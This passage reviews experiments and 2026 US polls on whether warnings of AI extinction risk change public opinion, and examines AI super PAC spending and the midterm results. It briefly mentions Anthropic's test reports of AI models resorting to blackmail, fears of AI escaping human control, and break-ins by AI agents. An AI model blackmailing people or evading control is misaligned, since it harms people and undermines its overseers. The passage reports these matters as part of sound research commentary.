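| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | 18 short messages, four at a time | Messages against one another | Which message would most move people to act |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 of their 815 Americans | Excerpts from three published warnings | Same people, before and after | Views on AI's risks, responsibility and effect on society |
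| Kestin and Soares | 89 of about 180 people at a Harvard event | A talk, a debate and audience questions, lasting about an hour | Same people, before and after | Estimated chance of extinction or severe disempowerment |

### Small and uneven increases in worry

In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did, but the videos featured Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, so their fame could explain some of the difference.

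The Existential Risk Observatory also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction. On average, 40 per cent placed AI higher after reading or watching the material, or named it for the first time. This is weaker evidence of a change of mind, because AI comes to mind easily when people have just read or watched something about it. The answers people gave beforehand are more informative. One of the researchers reported that more than 90 per cent had not mentioned AI, robots or anything similar.

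AI Impacts found a much smaller effect. In its main round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate after reading an argument, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 per cent. Among 500 people, that is about 100 increases and 75 decreases, a difference that could just barely be due to chance.

Some of the movement in the AI Impacts survey was noise. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, probably because they couldn't find the same spot twice. The dummy argument began with the claim that AI might threaten humanity, but the rest only covered how AI could contribute to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Survey participants who call an argument compelling may mean little more than that it was easy to read.

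In the first round of its survey, AI Impacts printed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In later rounds, without the objections, estimates rose overall. The rounds used different people, so the objections may not account for all of the difference. Still, the results suggest that testing a warning without counterarguments will exaggerate its effect outside the survey, where newspapers often quote a critic in the same article.

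The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners rely on it constantly. One reader of the results plausibly suggested that many participants would have found the experts reassuring, because the argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5 per cent, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24 per cent and a median of 11. With about 45 people per argument, a repeat of the experiment could easily produce a different ranking.

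Hou and colleagues tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes how people see it. They found hardly any immediate effect among the 718 people who read neutral explanations. To check that a single session could change anyone's views, they gave 97 others a "Doomsday" packet. It contained extracts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a news report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of models that resorted to blackmail in tests. They expected alarming text to change views, partly because Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen had reported in *Science Communication* in 2025 that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI.

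Afterwards, the Doomsday readers thought worse of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues found that the data fitted a change in this view about 147,000 times better than no change, a ratio called a Bayes factor. The readers also lost some confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. But the results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the central claim of the campaigners' warning, and there was evidence of little or no change in their views about AI replacing workers.

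The result on society is the most trustworthy of these because participants answered the same question twice. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked one set of questions before the reading and a different set afterwards, in the same order for everyone. If people tend to answer the second set more pessimistically, confidence would have fallen whatever they had read. The researchers could check this by comparing the Doomsday readers with those who read neutral explanations.

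### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin of the physics department questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections Kestin had gathered beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

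The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but mainly because the ranges people chose from were wide and the middle person moved from one to the next. Sixty-one per cent of people chose the same range both times.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who said they had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. An obvious explanation is that the experts already knew the arguments. Two people are far too few to show that experts become more sceptical when they hear the case debated.

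Kestin and Soares asked about previous knowledge only after the talk, which makes the comparison less reliable, because people who found the talk startling may have underestimated how much they had known. The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Soares also co-wrote the paper evaluating his own persuasiveness, although the surveys were anonymous and the paper lists most of its weaknesses.

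The event still adds to AI Impacts' result, because estimates rose even though Kestin put objections to Soares in front of the audience. The results may differ because Soares could answer. A reader had suggested that AI Impacts try this by printing a reply under each objection. If replies restore the effect, a debate would serve a campaigner better than a newspaper story in which the critic has the last word.

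### Fear and hope

An Oxford student wrote three articles about catastrophic risk from AI for an experiment. The fearful one described only the danger, the hopeful one focused on promising efforts to prevent it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fearful article raised people's ratings of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9 per cent of its readers chose the highest rating for existential risk, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

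The fearful article was not clearly the best at winning support for regulation. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible than readers of the fearful article found theirs, and were more inclined to think that regulation would work. The fearful article did best at winning support for a six-month pause.

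The student randomly assigned the articles, but not the emotions readers felt. People who were already worried about AI would probably have felt more fear while reading and also supported a pause more strongly, so fear itself may have contributed less than the analysis suggests. Still, it makes sense that frightened people want development to stop and that people who think rules work want rules. Each tone was also represented by only one article, so an unusually good paragraph could have caused the difference between tones. The student admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

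FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for communicators concerned with bias and the public interest, also advises against stories of inevitable harm. The institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the researchers ran a pilot survey to find a workable definition of AI, because their earlier research had shown that the public poorly understood what AI was. People's understanding of the term matters for every test described here, because a participant who pictures a chatbot may read a warning quite differently from one who pictures an army of robots.

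### The case against leading with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should stop opening with the risk of extinction. They take the danger seriously, writing that logical analysis and leading experts support the concern and that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But they claim that most people react differently, for three psychological reasons.

People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make them defend their existing view of the world and dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, so the rapid progress in *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

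A June 2025 poll covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But 57 per cent worried about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69 per cent worried about a child falling in love with an AI.

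They also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked slightly in May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, while those for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Both rose in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. They acknowledge that search data are a crude measure. Somebody alarmed by the statement might have searched for Hinton's name instead.

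For their message test in October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first and children also ranked high. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

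To decide whom to address, they asked people in the five countries to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, then used a computer to sort the people into 20 groups based on their answers. They recommend addressing two of these groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, use AI heavily, fear for their own jobs and often join protests. "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are older, wealthier and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry about the future of society.

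### What the ranking can and cannot show

The test shows that Americans in October 2025 preferred short messages about jobs and children to short messages about extinction. This is useful to someone writing a leaflet, but it doesn't show that the extinction messages persuaded nobody, because the method ranks messages against each other and some always rank lower. If one message persuaded ten people in a hundred to sign a petition and another persuaded five, the second would rank lower although it also worked. Without a comparison group that saw no message, nobody can tell whether both worked or neither did.

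Three messages are also a small sample for judging a whole theme. In the mental health theme, one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, did very badly. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A single badly written message about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way.

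The psychological explanation is an inference, as the paper's limitations section states. It also doesn't fit the results well. If people turn away from reminders of death, they should turn away from messages about weapons of mass destruction and news of a teenager's death. But messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction, and a boy's suicide produced the surge of searches that the paper holds up as a model. Lack of personal experience explains this pattern much better than fear of death does.

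Many people may reject the extinction message because they don't believe it. When pollsters asked Americans who disagreed with the one-sentence statement for their reasons, 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9 per cent thought AI would remain under human control. A wish to avoid thinking about death could still explain such answers, but a test would have to separate it from ordinary disbelief.

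World Guardians mostly don't think their own jobs are at risk, so the message that ranked best overall may not suit them. The paper breaks down the message test by characteristics such as age, sex and vote, but not by groups such as World Guardians. Worry about jobs is widespread, but it may not produce activists, because people in focus groups who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

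The paper is advice to campaigners as well as research. Seismic Foundation wrote it with the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and Blue State, a campaign agency. On the think tank's website, *From catastrophic to concrete* repeats the claim, which nobody has tested, that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe, but they concede that legislators might settle for age limits on chatbots.

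### The case for saying it plainly

That concession gives campaigners a good reason to mention extinction. A voter who fears losing her job may be satisfied with retraining and better unemployment benefits, neither of which makes superintelligence safer. If campaigners want a pause or a ban, they will probably have to explain what it would prevent. The Oxford experiment slightly supports the case for mentioning extinction, since support for a pause was highest among people who read the article that dwelt on catastrophe.

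Messages also raise questions of honesty. One reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's results objected to measuring success by how many people had "a new nightmare to stress them out". One of the researchers replied that people can handle their emotions, have a right to know, and would be angry to learn that someone had deliberately withheld the information. This is a strong reply if the danger is real. Voters would also trust a campaigner less if they learned that she had been talking about jobs mainly to get a law against something else, though a campaigner who cares about jobs for their own sake wouldn't have this problem.

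Short messages may also work less well for extinction than for other risks. People already know what it means to lose a job, but the argument that AI might escape control takes some explaining. Many British lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement after a 45-minute briefing. Although they had chosen to attend, their response suggests that the full argument can persuade people even if a slogan doesn't.

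The two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. In AI Impacts' survey, the arguments that most raised estimates of the risk were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival species raised them less. So a campaigner could talk about extinction and still start from something people recognise. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also give little reason to fear that mentioning extinction makes people care less about present harms.

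### Who gives the warning

Researchers know much less about messengers than about messages. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. These messages favoured AI rather than warning about it. In an online experiment about AI's environmental effects, it made hardly any difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

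AI scientists may be less persuasive than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports a survey in which Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because respondents thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Somebody who thinks AI scientists are reckless might ignore their advice, or might find them especially believable when they admit that their work is dangerous.

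No published experiment seems to have compared company employees, clergy and parents as messengers for warnings about AI, so advice to recruit more clergy or parents is guesswork. A researcher could easily test this by showing everyone the same paragraph and randomly varying whether it is attributed to an Anthropic engineer, a pastor, a mother of three or a professor.

### From survey answers to votes

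None of these tests checked people's views again weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, which would leave a rise of about 3.4 percentage points in its own surveys. Nobody has checked whether the same share lasts for warnings about AI. Nor has anyone shown whether people who hear the warning repeatedly, as they did in September 2026, become more concerned or get used to it.

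Participants also read under unusual conditions. Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 and excluded those who failed a comprehension test. Outside the experiment, most of the same people would have scrolled past the article. Those who did read it might still vote on other issues. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observed in March that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, so even voters who stayed worried might not have known which party to support.

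Activism requires more than a changed opinion. Readers of the Oxford student's fearful and hopeful articles were slightly more likely to say they would look for information about AI risk or talk about it within six months, but nobody checked whether they did. In a climate change study, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read letters written by AI as if from the future. The researchers concluded that such messages have clear limits even when they engage people emotionally, and that reading one may not be enough to change deeper beliefs.

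Campaigners could directly measure whether their messages lead people to act. ControlAI, for example, could send a random half of its subscribers a message about extinction and the other half a message about jobs, then count the emails each half sent to their representatives over the next six months. The result would show which message led to more emails, but not how to win over strangers, because subscribers already care about AI.

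## What polls and the 2026 US election show

Message tests record what people say a few minutes after reading a warning. In the autumn of 2026, pollsters questioned Americans who had come across the warnings in ordinary life, and on 3 November the country elected a new Congress. Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but it is much less clear that fear of extinction was the reason, and the election results can't show whether it was.

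### Three polls in September

Three national polls followed within three weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the CBS News/YouGov poll. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC).

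| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults questioned | Margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS/YouGov | 16 to 18 September | 2,051 | 2.5 points | Americans would slow AI development; very few would stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | 3 points | Slowing development would be a good thing, 55%; a bad thing, 13% |
| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September | 2,140 | 2.9 points | AI is developing too fast, 64%; about right, 27%; too slow, 8% |

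The AP-NORC question is about a problem, while the Reuters/Ipsos question is about a remedy. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still doubt that an American slowdown would help if China carried on. About a third of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or gave no answer, so a campaigner who quotes the 64 per cent as support for a slowdown is counting some people who may be undecided.

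Many Americans apparently accept President Trump's claim that the AI race with China matters but would still put safety first. CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China does. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which made people choose, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

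"Slow it, don't stop it" is close to what Dario Amodei asked for in his September essay. Its implications for the campaign to prohibit superintelligence are less clear, because such a ban would not affect today's chatbots and medical tools, so someone who doesn't want AI stopped altogether might well support it.

The party divide on AI depends heavily on the question asked. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported a poll of 1,004 voters, taken around the start of March, in which 52 per cent were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The figure was 58 per cent among Republicans and 63 per cent among very conservative voters. CBS found in September that views on AI did not closely follow party.

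Perhaps Republicans took "too fast" as a criticism of Trump, who had spent much of September refusing to slow AI down. They may also have changed their minds since March. A pollster could find out by asking the same people both questions.

### Had people already made up their minds?

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by repeating a question in the same words, as Reuters/Ipsos has done since March. The share of Americans who see AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, when only 11 per cent called the effect positive. No earlier negative figure in the series was higher. If the August sample was about the same size as September's, the margin of error for the change is roughly four points, so the three-point rise could easily be chance.

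Older polls used different wording, so they can't extend that trend, but they show that many Americans were already worried before September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right and 2 per cent thought it was too slow. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a May Economist/YouGov poll in which 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast. The lower figure in September doesn't show that Coxon reduced public concern. But the September figures don't stand out from the earlier ones, as they probably would if that month's warnings had persuaded a large part of the public.

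The same was true years earlier. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation and later polled Californians about SB 1047, had YouGov question 1,001 Americans. Vox reported that 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. News organisations without an interest in regulation found similar unease. In May 2023, before the one-sentence statement on extinction, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) described a poll in which 61 per cent believed AI could threaten civilisation.

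Opinion has still moved since then, though slowly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* finds that more people than in earlier years say AI does more harm than good, more expect it to reduce the number of jobs, and fewer trust businesses to use it responsibly. The share who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI has risen from 64 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it. So the worry isn't simply a fear of the unfamiliar that will fade as people get used to AI.

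Public opinion was mostly formed before the September warnings. The warnings did reach people, as 69 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Hearing this from the companies may have made worried people more certain or the subject more pressing for them, but none of these polls surveyed the same people before and after the warnings. Even a large shift in opinion would have been hard to attribute to Coxon, because it would also have followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents and local fights over data centres.

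### What people fear most

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents rated each goal separately.

In two polls, more people worried about other risks from AI than about AI acting outside human control. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Washington think tank FAI, asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards the economy. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worry about people using the models to harm others.

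Jobs come up in nearly every survey, and privacy also ranks high. In June, 53 per cent of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), and the fear varied little with age, sex or education. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported in April that 63 per cent of voters thought AI hurt people's privacy and 56 per cent thought it hurt American job creation.

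However, many Americans do worry about losing control of AI. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that in August 2025, 67 per cent of Americans said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not control, nearly as many as the 71 per cent who were concerned that it would put too many people out of work permanently. But "control" is a vague word. One person may be thinking of a machine that wipes out humanity and another of a program that turns down her loan without explanation, and both would tell a pollster that they want humans in charge.

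Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks on Interstate 35. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate people (Los Angeles Times). He seems to hold both fears, but a poll that allowed only one answer would presumably have recorded only his concern about his job.

### How much AI weighs with voters

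Many real voters resemble Ruth, the imaginary voter who worried about AI and voted on food prices. Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the midterms. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 84 per cent called the economy very important and 44 per cent said the same of AI, which ranked eleventh. The figure for AI was 54 per cent among people who planned to vote for Democrats and 34 per cent among those who planned to vote for Republicans.

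AI ranked eleventh in Pew's poll, but within two points of abortion and gun policy, which few people would call minor issues in an American election. Pew's respondents, however, chose from a list that included AI. AP-NORC offered no list in December 2025, when it let people name up to five problems for the government to work on. About four in ten named health care and about a third named the cost of living, according to AP's *These are Americans' biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025). Immigration also remained a common answer, and AI was not among the leading ones. AP-NORC's poll came nine months before the warnings of September 2026, so pollsters need to ask the question again.

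By October 2026, about four in ten voters wanted Congress to make new AI laws a high priority, while eight in ten wanted action on living costs and seven in ten wanted an end to the war with Iran (Boston 25 News, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

The five-country poll that Trippenbach and colleagues used suggests that concern also exceeds salience outside the United States. Larger international surveys need careful interpretation. Ipsos (2026), for example, interviewed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google, all online. In a country such as India, that leaves out many poorer and rural people, so a difference between Indian and German answers may partly reflect who has an internet connection.

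American voters who do care about AI also have difficulty knowing whom to vote for. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. An NBC News poll in March found much the same, with 20 per cent choosing the Republicans and 19 per cent the Democrats (Newsmax's *Poll* (2026)). Fox's April poll made voters look much more decided than they were, because Fox asked them to name one party or the other. They split 51 to 46 in favour of the Democrats.

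### Two funds with opposite aims

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence the next Congress's AI policy. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, set up in response, wants stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports total spending and results, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes the donors.

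| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

AI industry money therefore funded both sides. Greg Brockman is the president of OpenAI, and Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) points out that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to a nonprofit associated with the network could not be spent on elections. But money for other campaigning lets a group save its remaining funds for candidates,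 so the condition limits election spending less than it seems to.

Leading the Future won 85 per cent of its races and Public First 59 per cent. These figures mean very little, because a group can get a nearly perfect record by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy and notes that it also buys goodwill. Leading the Future backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI. By Sledge's count, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

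White also calculates that the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. That is a better measure, but it combines two industries, and about $64 million of the $75 million that went to losing campaigns was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race.

The advertisements make it even harder to treat the results as a judgement on AI. One of Leading the Future's first ads supported Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reports that it called him a "Trump conservative" and praised "promoting American technology investment", without mentioning AI. Viewers could have voted for Gober without learning that AI policy was at stake. In Kansas, a separate conservative group supporting Republican Senator Roger Marshall, Alliance for a Better Future, did promote AI, but it warned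 that left-wing politicians would regulate AI "for their benefit". Marshall lost his seat.

### Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, co-authored New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of advanced AI. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025 and spent more than $8 million against him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher and blamed AI "oligarchs".

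Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf, nearly twice what his opponents spent against him. His loss therefore isn't proof that the AI industry's money can end a political career.

The attack may even have helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores was far from the front of a crowded field when Leading the Future singled him out, and that becoming its first target boosted his campaign. Without the attack, he might have finished lower or he might have won, and nobody can tell which from one race.

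Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Manhattan Democrats did not reject it by choosing him. A voter who cared only about AI safety could have chosen either man. A race between two similar Democrats who disagreed about AI would have been much more informative.

The primary changed what the donors did. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's own employees, and in October the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The same month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The networks spent little in the autumn, for which there are two explanations that could both be true. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was, and Leading the Future said it had concentrated on primaries because money does more there to make a candidate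 known (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

### What the exit polls asked

The Democrats won Congress and the governorships of Texas and Georgia in November. Voters approved 40 of 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* quotes an investment analyst who thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

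The exit polls don't support him. NBC's figures come from NDTV Profit, Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). The CBS figure comes from CBS News (2026).

| Subject of the question | Exit poll | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | NBC | More harm than help, about two-thirds |
| Data centres as a factor in the vote for Congress | NBC | "Crucial", 23%; "major", 33% |
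| A new data centre in the voter's community | NBC | Oppose, 76% |
| Trump as a reason for the vote for the House | NBC | To oppose him, 44%; to support him, 16%; not a factor, 40% |
| Most important issue, from a list of six | NBC | Economy, 39%; democracy, 33%; immigration, 14%; health care, 8%; foreign policy, 4%; crime, 3% |
| Government corruption as a factor in the vote | CBS | Major, about nine in ten |

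The two figures on data centres add up to 56 per cent, but voters could call as many things major factors as they liked, and about nine in ten chose corruption, with the cost of living close behind. The Free Press Journal described the 56 per cent as voters who cited "AI and data centers", whereas Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. NBC did not include AI among its six choices for the most important issue, so that question can't show how many people would have picked it.

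None of these questions was about extinction or loss of control. Anyone who treats the election as a judgement on the campaigners' warning would have to show that fear of these outcomes changed how people voted, and most of what happened has better explanations.

Trump was very unpopular, which hurt Republicans whatever they thought about AI. CBS's early exit polls put his approval at 38 per cent, on course to be the lowest for any president at a midterm election. Stan reports that most Republicans in tight races lost, whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, Public First's Republicans should have done better than the others. In South Carolina, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Her defeat was a setback for the industry,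 but Republicans who weren't attacked this way were losing too.

The anger at data centres was mostly about the buildings themselves. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 Americans for their views on data centres in their own words. They report in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that 65 per cent opposed having one in their community. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers, and the researchers quote one who wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". Warnings about AI risk may therefore have contributed, but people who dislike noise and high utility bills would have opposed the buildings without them.

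The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and personal characteristics. This is the best evidence that the issue won the Democrats some votes. Its obvious weakness is that people often adopt the positions of candidates they already like. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) provides evidence against this effect, because most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott turned against data centres before the election but still lost.

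The 40 victories out of 41 also call for some caution, because measures like these tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, and Ohio alone had 21 of them.

In his election-night victory speech, Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, said that technology magnates "build bunkers" while warning that their own creation could wipe out humanity. His audience could enjoy the line without believing the warning. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still resent a billionaire who claims to be building it, and can vote the same way as someone who fears it.

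### What the winners have promised

Public First helped elect two new members of the House of Representatives who had written state AI laws: Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who made his record on AI central to his campaign. Their election matters more than the win rates because both already know how to draft such a law and what its opponents will say.

Other winners have been more specific about their plans, though mainly on subjects other than catastrophe. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who survived her primary with help from Public First, promised to regulate chatbots and to demand "federal transparency, accountability, and technical standards". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, wants the Democratic majority to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from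 AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised to send the companies a great many subpoenas. Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, has vowed to halt the construction of data centres. That would slow AI down somewhat if other states did the same, although companies could also build elsewhere. None of these promises includes pausing the development of advanced AI or banning superintelligence.

Leading the Future can't rely on the winners it backed to support its position either. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, called for "federal guardrails" and said AI might cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state regulation. Jimmy Panetta of California stayed closer to the group's position and stressed innovation.

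The network may not need many reliable allies. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Opponents can therefore block a strict law with 41 senators or the president, while supporters have to win over some of the Republicans who voted with Trump on AI before the election.
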